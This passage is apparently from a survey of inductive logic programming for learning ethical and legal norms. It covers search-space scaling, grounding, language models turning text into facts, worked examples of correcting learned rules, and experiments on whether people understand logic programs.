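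ILASP and FastLAS seem not to have been tried on either domain, but their scoring allows some predictions. If every verdict is a hard example, the learned rules must account for even the three or so claimants who fail only on contributions. A rule could use irrelevant features to refuse them, but it must not refuse any of the 1,200 eligible claimants. Each irrelevant yes-or-no condition excludes about half of the eligible claimants from refusal, so it would take about ten such conditions to exclude them all. Two conditions are enough if each specifies a missing contribution. The preference for short rules therefore favours the real condition, at least for the pairs of missing contributions that occur in those three cases.

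This advantage disappears when the learner is allowed to leave verdicts unexplained. If each unexplained verdict carries a penalty of 1 and a rule about two missing years carries a penalty of 3, the rule is worth adding only if it explains more than three otherwise unexplained cases. A learner that tolerates noise would probably omit contributions, as HeRO did. Real benefit decisions would require such tolerance. Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen report in *Argument Based Moderation of Benefit Assessment* that researchers have found very high error rates in the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom.

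Background knowledge offers a better solution. If the designer defines a predicate that counts the years paid, the whole condition becomes one rule:

```
ineligible(P) :- years_paid(P,N), N < 4.
```

This rule is about as long as a rule for a single pair, but it can explain all the relevant cases. Možina and colleagues likewise suggest constructing a feature that sums the contributions. A designer who supplies the count must already suspect that the number of years matters, regardless of which years they are.

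### Noticing that a readable rule is wrong

The usual argument for rule learners is that people can see when a rule is wrong. That is true of CN2's rule against claimants over 89, since even a reader who doesn't know the regulations would doubt that a benefit for pensioners excludes the oldest ones. The omission of the contributions condition is much harder to notice. Nothing in the learned rules looks odd, so only a reader who already knows the condition will see that it is missing. Most of the faults in the table are omissions, so readability gives less protection than it appears to.

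Even readers who know the right rule can overlook an error. HeRO's printed theory denies the benefit when the patient is an in-patient and the hospital is near, which is the opposite of the actual condition. Taken literally, the theory would exclude about half of the eligible claimants, so it could not be 99.8% accurate. The error is probably in a feature name or in the printing. Johnston and Governatori list the correct conditions on the same page and describe the correspondence as very high. Možina and colleagues print the rule in another form, also reversed, and call it correct.

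The paper on ABALearn contains a similar example, in which sample rules impose a duty to repair damage after a breach of a statutory duty, unless the act caused the damage. Under Dutch law, the duty exists only if the act caused the damage. Vasileiadis and colleagues apply the rules to a new case and conclude that there is no duty, although an earlier table in their paper contains a case with the same ten features in which there is one. They may have meant the rules only to illustrate the format. Still, a rule's readability helps expose an error only if someone compares the rule with the law or with a case.

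### When nobody knows the right rule

Steging and colleagues define a rationale as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. In artificial data, the same rule produces the decisions and justifies them. In a real benefits office, the rule that clerks follow can differ from the legal rule. If the clerks routinely forget to check contributions, a learned rule without that condition describes their practice correctly but misstates the law. Možina and colleagues consider it useful to discover both rules, since comparing them would show where the office departs from the legislation.

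Courts publish reasons for their decisions, but these do not settle whether a learned rule is the real reason. Governatori and Stranieri describe identifying the *ratio decidendi*, the principle on which a court decided a case, as one of the most controversial issues in law. In ethics, there is usually even less evidence to check a learned rule against. The verdicts on slogans and care robots were not based on a statute or an agreed principle.

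Near misses can still show which conditions a particular judge's verdicts depend on. Steging and colleagues use the same idea in their test sets, but they take the correct answers from a known rule. Here the compliance officer has to judge every new case. She can test whether her verdicts depend on consent or on scanned forms by judging a disclosure the client agreed to by phone. Nobody has to know the whole rule to construct such a case, but someone has to think of the condition to vary.

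An expert's verdicts may not match the reasons she gives. She might sincerely say that only consent matters, yet be more lenient when the client's account is small. A learner that includes account size would then predict her verdicts better, while one that follows her stated reasons would produce a rule she could defend. Adding reasons to cases, as Možina and colleagues did, favours the stated reasons. This is sensible for a code of conduct, but the resulting rule may describe her behaviour less accurately.

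When several people judge the cases, they may not share a single reason for their decisions. Suppose one officer condemns disclosures because the client did not consent, and another because they harm the client. If the harmful disclosures in the file are exactly the ones made without consent, the officers reach the same verdicts for different reasons. A rule about consent would give the first officer's reason but not the second's, and a rule about scanned forms would give neither. The officers' high rate of agreement on the original cases hides this difference, but they would disagree about a harmful disclosure made with consent.

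Some philosophers would say that a correct moral principle explains why the verdicts are right, whether or not any judge had it in mind. On that view, the judges' reasons are only evidence, and a learned rule could improve on all of them. Others would accept a principle if the judges still endorse it after considering its consequences. Recovering the judges' actual reasons is not enough on either view. If the officer's verdicts depend on the size of the account, a learner that detects this has found her real reason, but the firm should not make it a rule.

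## How far the method scales

The norms in the earlier sections use a few predicates, and a reader could check most of the learned rules by hand. A company code or a statute is much larger. Whether ILP can learn rules on that scale depends partly on computing time and partly on who supplies the facts about each case.

### Counting the possible rules

Suppose a designer wants rules for `violation(A)` and has n yes-or-no predicates. A rule body may contain up to three of them, each with or without `not`. There are C(n,k) × 2^k bodies with k conditions, because the learner chooses k of the n predicates and then decides whether to negate each one. For ten predicates, the total is:

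```
1 + 10×2 + 45×4 + 120×8 = 1,161
```

A norm often needs several rules, and these 1,161 bodies can form about 261 million sets of up to three rules. The table shows how the numbers grow. The times are based on a computer testing a million sets per second. The last column applies the earlier bound on random cases, with an error rate of at most 10% and 95% confidence.

| Predicates | Rule bodies | Sets of up to three rules | Time to test every set | Random cases needed |
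|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,161 | 261 million | 4 minutes | 224 |
| 20 | 9,921 | 163 billion | 45 hours | 289 |
| 100 | 1,313,601 | 3.8 × 10^17 | 12,000 years | 435 |

Going from 10 to 20 predicates makes the search 624 times longer but adds only 65 judged cases. A larger vocabulary therefore increases computing time much more than the number of judged cases, at least for a learner that tests every set.

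Predicates that relate several things increase the number of possible rule bodies further. With two variables of the same type, five two-place predicates give 20 possible conditions (5 × 2²) before negation, and therefore 9,921 bodies, the same as 20 yes-or-no predicates. With four variables, they give 80 conditions and 670,081 bodies, although some of these bodies differ only in the names of their variables.

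### Grounding, recursion, hidden predicates and thresholds

Before a solver can compute what a rule implies, it has to ground the rule, which means replacing the variables with actual objects and times. The corrected rule for downloads in the file-sharing institution has variables for two agents, a block and a time step. It has 315 possible instances with three agents, five blocks and seven steps, and would have ten billion with 100 agents, 1,000 blocks and 1,000 steps.

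Solvers can leave out instances whose conditions can never hold. If the log contains one request per step, only about 1,000 instances of the correct rule remain. This helps less during learning, because many candidate rules lack the condition about requests, including the absurd revision that made every agent download every available block.

D'Asaro measured the effect of extra variables on a small task with eight objects, where the correct rule needs two variables. FastLAS took 0.06 seconds when allowed two variables per rule, 0.09 seconds with three and 1.7 seconds with four. With five, he stopped it after two minutes. FastLAS gave the same answer every time it finished. Norms can easily need this many variables. A rule about which employee may send which client's data to which recipient at what time has four, and adding a manager who must approve the disclosure makes five.

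Some norms are also recursive, meaning that a rule's head predicate appears in its own body. Delegated authority is an example:

```
authorised(X) :- delegated(Y,X), authorised(Y).
```

ILASP can learn a rule like this, but FastLAS can't. D'Asaro suggests putting the recursive part into the background knowledge and letting the learner use the result. The designer then has to decide in advance that authority passes down a chain, which may be the point in dispute.

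Hidden predicates, such as permissions in a log that records only violations, add another cost. To learn them, FastLAS has a slower algorithm that starts with abduction, as XHAIL does. In one of D'Asaro's examples, an agent moves around a grid, and the background knowledge derives a violation whenever it makes an invalid move. From one trace with a violation and one without, FastLAS learned which moves are valid (with plainer variable names and without the type conditions):

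```
valid_move(C,T) :- agent_at(D,T), adjacent(D,C).
```

This plausible-looking rule wrongly makes standing still a violation, because no cell is adjacent to itself. The agent never stands still in either trace, so a faster computer would not have helped the learner correct the rule.

If the learner had to list every possible numeric threshold, "at least N km/h" alone would stand for 121 conditions, one for each whole number from 0 to 120. FastLAS instead derives thresholds from the values in the examples. When D'Asaro gave it acceptable speeds of 60 and 80 and unacceptable speeds of 30 and 110, it returned the range from 60 to 80, the narrowest of the 900 whole-number ranges that fit these four cases. By default, FastLAS also limits each rule to one numeric quantity, so it can't learn a norm about both speed and weight unless the user raises the limit.

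### How ILASP, FastLAS and Popper shorten the search

ILASP begins by listing every rule that the templates allow. Its recent versions then run a conflict-driven search, which proposes the best hypothesis so far, looks for an example that it fails to explain, and works out a requirement that any hypothesis must meet to explain that example. In the task with five judged acts, the rule that every disclosure is a violation fails on a2, where the client had consented. ILASP then requires that no learned rule have a body that is true of a2. This also eliminates the other two rules that ignore consent, so ILASP doesn't have to test them separately. Many similar examples therefore add little work, but a large vocabulary can make the initial list of rules too long to complete, in which case the search never starts.

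FastLAS avoids this list by building candidate rules from the examples. The small set it keeps always contains enough rules to form a best hypothesis. For a vocabulary with one head template, two body templates and one variable, D'Asaro shows that ILASP lists ten rules, while FastLAS, given a single example, keeps one. On the project-management log, FastLAS took roughly 20 seconds on a laptop to learn the longer of its two policies. It can also save its analysis and reuse it when new cases arrive, with results as good as if it had processed all the cases together. The tradeoff is that FastLAS cannot learn recursive rules or weak constraints.

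Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel published in 2021, learns from failed hypotheses. If it tests a rule with three conditions and the rule forbids an act that the officer accepted, the rule fails. Removing conditions can only make the rule broader, so its seven shorter versions must fail too, as must every set of rules that contains any of the eight. With ten predicates, Popper can use this one failure to eliminate about 5.4 million of the 261 million sets.

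Pruning is safe as long as adding a rule never removes a conclusion. This holds if `not` applies only to background facts, such as recorded consent. But if the learner also has to define `excused(A)`, adding a rule can remove a violation that the hypothesis previously implied, so a set that contains a failed rule may turn out to be correct. Norms with learned exceptions therefore need more careful pruning.

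The results of published speed comparisons depend heavily on the task. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) compares learners on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated images in three classes. The task is to find the rule behind each class, for example that the image contains a grey sphere and a red cube. A language model described the images, and each learner looked for rules in groups of five.

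| Learner | Accuracy on validation images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ILASP | Did not finish within five minutes per instance | Did not finish within five minutes per instance |
| Popper | 26% | 47% |
| Metagol | 88% | 82% |

Metagol, an older ILP system, usually finished within ten seconds. But it must be given the full form of a rule in advance, with only the predicates left to fill in, and the language model had proposed suitable forms. A program converted the same proposals into looser restrictions for ILASP and Popper. The comparison therefore measures both search speed and how well each system could use the proposals. It is also weak evidence of how ILASP performs on other material. In the story tasks of Borroto and colleagues, ILASP learned from 1,000 examples per task, and the tasks it solved without help took 40 seconds on average.

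### Published norms beside a real law

The normative applications described in earlier sections are small:

| Application | Vocabulary | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans (XHAIL) | 4 conditions | 5 answers | 1 rule |
| Insulin (XHAIL) | 1 predicate | 6 situations | 1 rule |
| Refusal of treatment (MedEthEx) | 3 duties | 4 dilemmas | 4 clauses |
| Assisted driving (GenEth) | 5 duties | 6 dilemmas | 5 disjuncts |
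| File sharing (ASPAL) | Events and fluents of one institution | 1 trace with 6 requests | 2 revised rules, 1 new rule |
| Project management (FastLAS) | 13 attributes | 449 requests | About 55 rules, or 9 with penalties |

The project-management log is by far the largest, but it came from an artificial policy, so nobody had to judge its cases.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers the same ground as the norm on client data, has 99 articles. The first paragraph of Article 6 lists six grounds on which an organisation may process personal data, and consent is only one of them. As a program, the paragraph looks roughly like this:

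```
violation(A) :- processes(A), not lawful(A).
lawful(A)    :- consent(A).
lawful(A)    :- needed_for_contract(A).
lawful(A)    :- legal_duty(A).
lawful(A)    :- vital_interest(A).
lawful(A)    :- public_task(A).
lawful(A)    :- legitimate_interest(A), not overridden(A).
```

This single paragraph needs more rules than any hand-judged application in the table. To learn it, a system would need, for each ground, at least one case where only that ground applies. It would also need a predicate for whether a person's rights override the organisation's interest, which lawyers could dispute as much as any verdict.

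Work on criminal law has also covered only a small part of a code. Dreossi tested ILASP on some of the articles that distinguish theft from robbery in the Italian Criminal Code, whose articles are numbered up to 734. In her wider research, which includes weather forecasting and image recognition, she finds that the data are often too complex or too wide for ILP to learn accurate rules directly.

A learner doesn't need to learn a whole statute from cases, however, because the text already states most of the rules. It could concentrate on the terms that the text leaves vague. It could also learn each norm of a company code separately, which makes the search much smaller. If a code has 50 norms and each needs up to three rules from its own ten predicates, the separate searches cover 13 billion sets of rules, whereas a search through all combinations of the 50 norms would cover about 10^421.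 Separate learning requires compliance officers to record which norm an employee breached, because a verdict of "violation" alone can't be assigned to the right search.

### Turning text and images into facts

Even a fast learner needs a description of each case. The 449 access requests have up to 5,837 attribute values between them, which a computer system can record automatically. If the cases were 449 emails to customers instead, somebody would have to read each one and decide which predicates apply.

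Language models can do much of this work when the text is simple. Borroto and colleagues tested their system, LLM2LAS, on bAbI, a collection of 20 kinds of question about short artificial stories. The language model Llama 3.3 translates "Mary moved to the bathroom" into `go_to(mary,bathroom)` and also writes the mode declarations. When the system answers a training question wrongly, ILASP learns rules from the correct answer.

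| Result | Kinds of question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without help | 15 | 100% |
| Solved after the researchers added a rule for counting | 1 | 100% |
| Solved after they changed the task to avoid recursion | 1 | 97.8% |
| Not solved | 3 | |

One unsolved kind of task involves statements such as "Mary gave the apple to John", which relate three things at a particular time. These statements made the search space too large for ILASP to build. A disclosure of client data has the same form, since someone discloses a client's data to a recipient. The other two unsolved kinds require several ideas that the stories never state, for example that receiving something means possessing it.

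The stories are also easier than emails. They contain four people, six places and three objects. Borroto and colleagues print a prompt that lists the predicate names the model may use, so the model translates sentences into a vocabulary that people chose. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could choose the right vocabulary for an ethical code.

Images produce many more errors. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* gives the rate of each kind of mistake when a language model described the CLEVR-Hans images, along with the rate at which the full system, ILP-CoT, corrected it:

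| Facts in the correct description | Missing facts | Redundant facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50%, of which 36% corrected | 86%, of which 25% corrected | 28%, all corrected |
| 4 | 55%, of which 46% corrected | 81%, of which 28% corrected | 20%, all corrected |
| 5 | 41%, of which 13% corrected | 69%, of which 8% corrected | 24%, all corrected |

Missing facts are especially harmful when norms use negation as failure. If the model omits a client's consent, an innocent employee appears guilty, and if it omits the disclosure itself, a breach goes undetected. A redundant fact does less direct damage, but it makes the learner more likely to find a rule that fits the examples only by coincidence.

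Accuracy depends heavily on perception. In the same study, NEUMANN, another system that learns logical rules from images, reached 97% on the test images when its designers had first trained its vision component on similar pictures, and 68% when they had not. For norms, better vision would solve only part of the problem, because labels such as "sensitive slogan" are also moral judgments. If a model applied these labels, the firm could no longer ask the person responsible what they had meant.

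### Where the 2026 pipeline gets its norms

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from 2026, describes a pipeline for training reinforcement learning agents to follow norms. The agent learns by trial and error, while a separate program evaluates stakeholders' arguments about whether a norm applies. In the tests, the agent drives a simulated taxi under norms such as a ban on speeding.

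The user has to supply the norms, although the thesis calls the pipeline end-to-end. Its learning algorithm, ARIA, starts from a known norm and uses records of behaviour to find the exceptions. It represents them as a graph of arguments, in which one reason can suspend the norm and another can restore it. Although ARIA is not an ILP system, ILP designers could split the problem the same way, since the search for exceptions to a single norm is much smaller than the search for a whole code. ARIA's accuracy tests use standard classification datasets, so they provide little evidence about norms in particular.

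Users can choose among existing methods for finding the norms themselves, and the thesis reviews about 35 of these. Methods based on observing other agents can miss a prohibition that everybody obeys, because the log then contains no breach or sanction. Text-based methods also make mistakes. About a quarter of what Norms Miner extracts from the bug reports of software projects is not a norm, and it misses about a quarter of the norms in them (precision 0.73, recall 0.74). None of the reviewed methods uses audio or video.

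### What ILP adds when a language model can draft the rules

A language model can write a plausible privacy rule in seconds, without templates or a search. The best evidence that ILP still helps comes from experiments that remove only ILP from a system. On the CLEVR-Hans test images, ILP-CoT scored 82%, while the same procedure without ILP scored 36%.

*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* also describes tasks in which the system has to work out a rule from images that a user likes and dislikes. With five images of each kind, human raters judged 63% of ILP-CoT's rules completely correct, compared with 34% for GPT-4o following a similar procedure without ILP. GPT-4o did better, at 42%, when it saw only the five liked images, so it made poor use of the contrast between liked and disliked ones. Such contrasts matter for learning norms because acceptable cases force a learner to add exceptions to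 a prohibition.

These results involve older or smaller models, and ILP made much less difference on harder puzzles. On 400 tasks from ARC-AGI-1, which ask for the pattern behind a few pairs of coloured grids, adding ILP raised the number solved from 37 to 41 with GPT-4o, from 40 to 45 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 29 to 30 with Qwen-max. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, scored 97.5% on the benchmark. The ALBI experiments showed that a capable model with a checker can find many rules that used to require a specialised search, although Popper was faster.

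An ILP system can determine whether more than one rule fits the judged cases, while a checker can only confirm that a drafted rule fits them. Given a yes-or-no question about a new case, FastLAS returns the best-scoring hypothesis for each answer. Suppose a designer gives it the first four of the five judged acts and asks whether disclosing data to a colleague without consent is a violation. For "yes", FastLAS would return the rule that forbids every disclosure without consent, and for "no", the longer rule that forbids only disclosures to outsiders. The designer would see that the cases don't settle the question. If FastLAS found no hypothesis for one of the answers, she would know that every rule in the language bias that fits the cases gives the other answer.

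That guarantee covers only the predicates in the templates, and the templates may leave out court orders. A language model trained on text about privacy law might include them without being prompted to. Borroto and colleagues propose using language models this way, to add common knowledge to the background before ILASP starts, but have not yet built this step into their system.

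## Inspecting and correcting learned rules

A firm that adopts learned rules has to check them beforehand and correct them when they give a bad verdict. Because the rules are text that a program can run, people can do this in several ways:

| What a person can do | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | Compare each condition with the intended norm | A missing condition leaves nothing to notice |
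| Ask which rule produced a verdict | List the rule, the facts it used and the exceptions the program could not derive | The verdict may depend on a missing record |
| Trace a rule to its cases | List the judged cases that the rule explains | The case behind an exception may belong to another rule |
| Edit a rule | Add or delete a condition or a whole rule | Other verdicts may change |
| Add a counterexample and relearn | Search for rules that fit the old cases and the new one | Rules that worked well may change too |
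| Fix part of the rule set | Let the learner revise only the rest | Any fault in the fixed part remains |

### One correction from start to finish

Suppose a firm has learned three rules from five judged acts:

```
r1: violation(A) :- discloses(A), not excused(A).
r2: violation(A) :- deletes(A), not excused(A).
r3: excused(A)   :- consented(A).
```

Staff may not disclose or delete client data without the client's consent. A clerk tells an ambulance crew about an unconscious client's allergies. Under the rules, this is a violation, but the compliance officer considers it acceptable, so r1 is too broad.

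The officer asks which rule produced the verdict. It was r1, because the clerk disclosed data and the program could not derive an excuse. Only r3 provides excuses, and the client had not consented. The obvious remedy is to add another excuse:

```
r4: excused(A)   :- emergency(A).
```

The disclosure to the ambulance crew, c6, now passes. The officer also reruns the five old cases:

| Case | Act | Consent | Emergency | Officer's verdict | Verdict with r4 |
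|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Disclosure | no | no | violation | violation |
| c2 | Disclosure | yes | no | no violation | no violation |
| c3 | Deletion | no | no | violation | violation |
| c4 | Deletion | yes | no | no violation | no violation |
| c5 | Deletion | no | yes | violation | **no violation** |
| c6 | Disclosure | no | yes | no violation | no violation |

In c5, a clerk deleted a client's records during a flood to make room for a backup. The officer had judged this a violation, but r4 excuses it. She never changed the rule about deletion, but both prohibitions depend on `excused`, so r4 affects both. Collecting exceptions under one name lets a designer add an exception in a single line, but that line applies to every norm that uses the name.

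The officer deletes r4, adds c6 to the judged cases and runs the learner again, asking for the rules nearest to the original three. One added condition is enough:

```
r1: violation(A) :- discloses(A), not excused(A), not emergency(A).
```

An excuse that covers only disclosures in an emergency would also fit all six cases, but it would require a new rule. With these predicates, adding or deleting any other single condition would leave at least one verdict wrong. The officer could also have added the condition to r1 by hand, but she would still have needed to record c6. None of the first five cases involves a disclosure in an emergency, so a learner that started again from those five would have no evidence for the exception. The earlier cases are needed too, because without c5, r4 would have passed every check.

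The new r1 may still be wrong, because it lets staff disclose anything to anyone in an emergency, including a journalist who phones about the accident. To narrow the exception, the officer would have to add such a call as a seventh case and give the learner a predicate for the recipient.

### Why a small edit can have distant effects

A new rule adds conclusions, but with negation as failure the effect reverses each time it passes through a `not`. To predict what an edit can do, we can follow the predicates that depend on it and count the `not`s along each route. One `not` separates an excuse from a violation, so r4 could only remove violations. If the firm also pays a bonus to every employee without a violation, two `not`s separate an excuse from a bonus, so r4 could add bonuses. When one route to a conclusion has an odd number of `not`s and another has an even number, the edit can add the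 conclusion in one case and remove it in another.

A loop can be worse. Suppose the program already places every violation under review, and the officer adds a rule to stop anyone from being punished twice:

```
under_review(A) :- violation(A).
excused(A)      :- under_review(A).
```

These two lines leave the program with no answer set, although both look harmless. If the disclosure in c1 is a violation, it is under review and therefore excused, so it is not a violation. If it is not a violation, nothing excuses it, so it is one. Without an answer set, the solver returns no verdicts, even on unrelated acts.

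Edits can also affect later events when the rules concern permissions and obligations that persist. A rule that wrongly ends a permission on Monday can turn an ordinary act on Friday into a violation. Rerunning the cases is therefore a more reliable check than reading the edited line, and it usually requires only computing time because people have already given their verdicts.

### Links to cases, answer sets and a teacher

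GenEth's interface shows each clause of the learned principle in plain language, above a graph that links every case to its features, its duties and the clause it satisfies. The ethicist can add, edit or delete cases. Anderson and Anderson intend these links to help justify a machine's actions, because the machine could cite the clause that determined its choice and the cases behind that clause. They also suggest that a clause might carry a degree of certainty, perhaps based on how large a majority of ethicists supported its cases. A reviewer could then start with the least certain clauses.

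The links leave out part of the explanation. In the driving principle, one disjunct favours keeping to the speed limit unless doing so is much worse at preventing harm. The only training case that satisfies this disjunct is the driver who speeds for no apparent reason, and that case does not explain the exception. The exception comes from the drive to the hospital, which satisfies a different disjunct. A better way to find the source of a condition is to delete it and rerun the cases. If we delete the condition on harm, only the hospital case gets the wrong verdict. If deleting a condition changes no verdict, none of the cases supports it.

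Corapi and colleagues compare their method of revising institutions to regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after every change. They add a constraint to the program to reject any answer set that lacks the outcomes the designer expects. If the solver finds no answer set, the rules fail at least one use case, and the learner proposes revisions. Each revision comes with an answer set that shows its consequences.

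This is how the designer of the file-sharing institution noticed unwanted violations in a revision that had passed its use case. A designer could make such checks routine by comparing all violations before and after each edit, including those in situations nobody has judged. Testing the use cases one at a time would also help, because a failure of the combined program doesn't show which use case caused it.

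Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022) describe a care robot called Hal that learns from a human teacher called Robin. Robin asks a question about a new request, such as whether Dave is diabetic, and this question identifies the predicate that the rule will depend on. Robin then helps Hal label its observations, and Hal learns a rule and adds it to its knowledge base.

The lessons deal with new situations rather than mistakes in rules Hal has already learned. Hal refuses to help Sara go to the gym and tells her the reason is her positive COVID-19 test. Sara could reply that she has since tested negative, but Dyoub and colleagues describe no way for her objection to reach Robin or change the rule.

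Their second learned rule shows why someone should run the rules as well as read them. As printed, it makes going out unethical for anyone who is `positive`, but the data and the templates use the predicate `positiveCovid`. A reader will probably understand the rule anyway, but a solver can't derive `positive` for anyone, so it would never classify an outing as unethical. Rerunning the two outings that Robin had judged unethical would expose the error.

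### Do people understand learned rules?

Experiments support a more limited claim about how easily people understand logic rules than some researchers make. In their 2020 paper on machine ethics, Dyoub and colleagues state that people can easily understand such rules. Fossemò and colleagues say that even non-experts can understand the rules ILASP learns, because the rules translate easily into natural language.

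Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, measured how accurately people could apply a program to new cases after studying it briefly. They wanted to meet a standard set in 1988 by Donald Michie, who called a learner "ultra-strong" if the people it teaches do better than people who study only the data.

Their first experiment involved 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. The students saw programs for four family relations, such as grandparent and ancestor, under the uninformative name `p`. For each program, they answered seven questions and tried to give the relation a meaningful name. Students who named a relation correctly also answered more questions correctly, averaging 6.56 against 5.04 for grandparent and 5.75 against 3.08 for ancestor. Only 32 of the 78 recognised the ancestor relation,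 which is recursive.

Familiar predicate names made the programs easier to understand. Shortening a program with an extra predicate helped much less. Defining `parent` as a separate predicate reduces the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three. However, the students' scores improved only in the hardest condition, and the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.09). A designer therefore can't assume that moving exceptions into a separate predicate such as `excused` will make a norm easier to read.

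The printed version of "grandfather" with the extra predicate is itself faulty. It defines a grandparent on the father's side, so it includes a father's mother and leaves out a mother's father. If the students saw this version, that may partly explain why only 28 of them gave the expected name.

The second experiment used an invented chemistry with the same structure as the grandparent relation. Of 43 students, 22 first had to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, and 5.24 after seeing the rules that the ILP system Metagol had learned. The students who saw the rules from the start scored 4.33, so practice alone can't explain the improvement.

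The initial score of 1.76 probably understates what the students could do. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, so guessing on those alone would have earned about 2.5 points. Many students must have left questions unanswered or chosen not to guess.

### When explanations make people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found that learned rules can also reduce people's performance. They first tried to teach noughts and crosses strategies to undergraduates, schoolchildren and online participants, but found no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

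The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories and win by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The main analysis covered 58 online participants whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Half practised with the correct answers, and the other half also saw explanations in words and pictures, derived from rules an ILP system had learned. Everyone then chose moves in 15 new positions without explanations.

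Participants who had seen explanations did better than the others at two-move wins (p = 0.028). Explanations made no significant difference to one-move wins. For three-move wins, the group with explanations got worse after the training (p = 0.005). The analysis of a second test covered only nine students, seven with explanations and two without, too few to support a conclusion.

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window". A rule helps if people can learn it and if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for one-move wins doesn't help because looking for the winning move is just as easy. The rule for three-move wins is too long for people to learn. It has seven clauses, while participants' descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of about two clauses for the online group and four for the students.

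Ai and colleagues' formula gives 2^(5n) possible programs with n clauses for this game, or about a million with four clauses and 34 billion with seven. The window needs an independent test because they estimated its limits from the same experiment whose results it is meant to explain.

A reviewer of norms may cope with more clauses than these players, since she can keep the rules in front of her and let a solver apply them. But she also has to explain what is wrong with a rule, and the players were poor at putting rules into words. Even among the online participants who had seen explanations, only two of 37 descriptions of the two-move strategy were high quality.

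*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) continues this work by looking at teaching concepts in sequence, so that people can build on definitions they have already learned. According to the subtitle of *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations from language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching people an active learning strategy. Firms that plan to have a language model explain their rules to staff may face the same problem.

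None of these experiments used obligations or prohibitions. The 2018 and 2020 experiments also measured how well people use a rule, whereas a reviewer has to notice when a rule is wrong. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a set of norms, such as a missing exception or a swapped variable. One group of reviewers would only read the rules, and another could also run cases through them. Counting the faults each group found and the correct rules each rejected would show whether reading the rules is enough to review them.

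### Correcting the explanation

A learned rule can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the example of the scanned consent forms, a rule about scans predicted every verdict correctly, so no case on file could have shown that the rule was wrong. An expert who saw the explanation could still object to it.

*Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (Schmid and Finzel, 2020) extends the ILP system Aleph to allow such objections. Medical experts can ask for an explanation in words, then correct the decision, the explanation or both. These corrections constrain what the system learns next. For the consent forms, a constraint could forbid any rule that mentions scans, and the learner would need another condition that fits the same verdicts, such as consent.

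A constraint on explanations can rule out more candidate rules than an extra case can, so a mistaken constraint also does more damage. If an expert wrongly dismisses a condition as irrelevant, the learner can't use it, however many later cases indicate that it matters.

### Long lists and rules that look sensible

FastLAS learned 55 rules from the project-management log, which are harder to check than three. Showing reviewers only the rules behind a particular verdict reduces the number they have to read. This helps them find a wrong rule but not a missing one, and for a condition such as `not excused(A)` they still have to check every rule that provides an excuse.

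Another answer is to present the rules differently. Muggleton and colleagues describe two experiments, one in 2011 and another in 2016. In the first, people answered questions more accurately and quickly with decision tables than with the other formats tested. In the second, people described classes three times as accurately from separate rules as from an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) considers support for learning well-structured sets of rules crucial for people to accept learned models in complex domains. It found no system that could learn deeply structured theories for realistic problems.

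A short rule can also be hard to check if its predicates are obscure or contain unstated moral judgments. Muggleton and colleagues suggest that when someone struggles to name a predicate, the system could show examples of things the predicate applies to. For `sensitiveSlogan`, a reviewer could look at ten slogans with the label and ten without it. She might disagree with the labels even though she had accepted the rule.

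Reviewers may also accept a rule because it sounds reasonable. Ai and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can rely too heavily on a system's explanations even when the system is wrong. In a 2009 study described by Muggleton and colleagues, explaining why a system had acted as it did increased both understanding and trust, but more trust is good only if the system is reliable. A simple safeguard is to have reviewers judge a new case before they see the rule or its verdict, so that they can't just repeat the explanation.

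### Who may change a norm?

Someone who can edit a rule may not have the authority to change it. Corapi and colleagues leave the choice among revisions to the designer. GenEth is meant to follow a consensus of ethicists, and Hal has one teacher. The people the rules affect have no formal say in any of these systems.

Some corrections require no authority over the norm. For example, anyone who understands the program can replace `positive` with `positiveCovid`, because the intended rule is clear. The officer's exception for emergencies may require that authority. If the firm had always accepted such disclosures, she corrected a mistake in the learned rule, but otherwise she made new policy. The program looks the same either way, so the firm needs a record of who approved the change and why.

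Access to cases and templates needs to be restricted along with access to the rules, because people can change a norm through any of them. Adding c6 led the learner to rewrite r1. Deleting c5 would have allowed r4 to pass the tests, and GenEth's interface lets its user delete cases. A firm that deliberately changes a norm has to retire old verdicts that conflict with the new one, but this should require the same approval as editing a rule.

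A firm can place norms it cannot change, such as those from a statute, in the fixed part of the program. It can also decide when corrections take effect. Corapi and colleagues revise norms before a system goes into use, which leaves time for review. Hal adds rules while it works, so a mistaken lesson from Robin could affect the next resident who asks for help.

Most people can't read logic programs, but they can still help judge a proposed edit if the firm shows them which verdicts it would change. A resident such as Sara may not understand negation as failure, but she can say whether someone who has since tested negative should be allowed to go to the gym.
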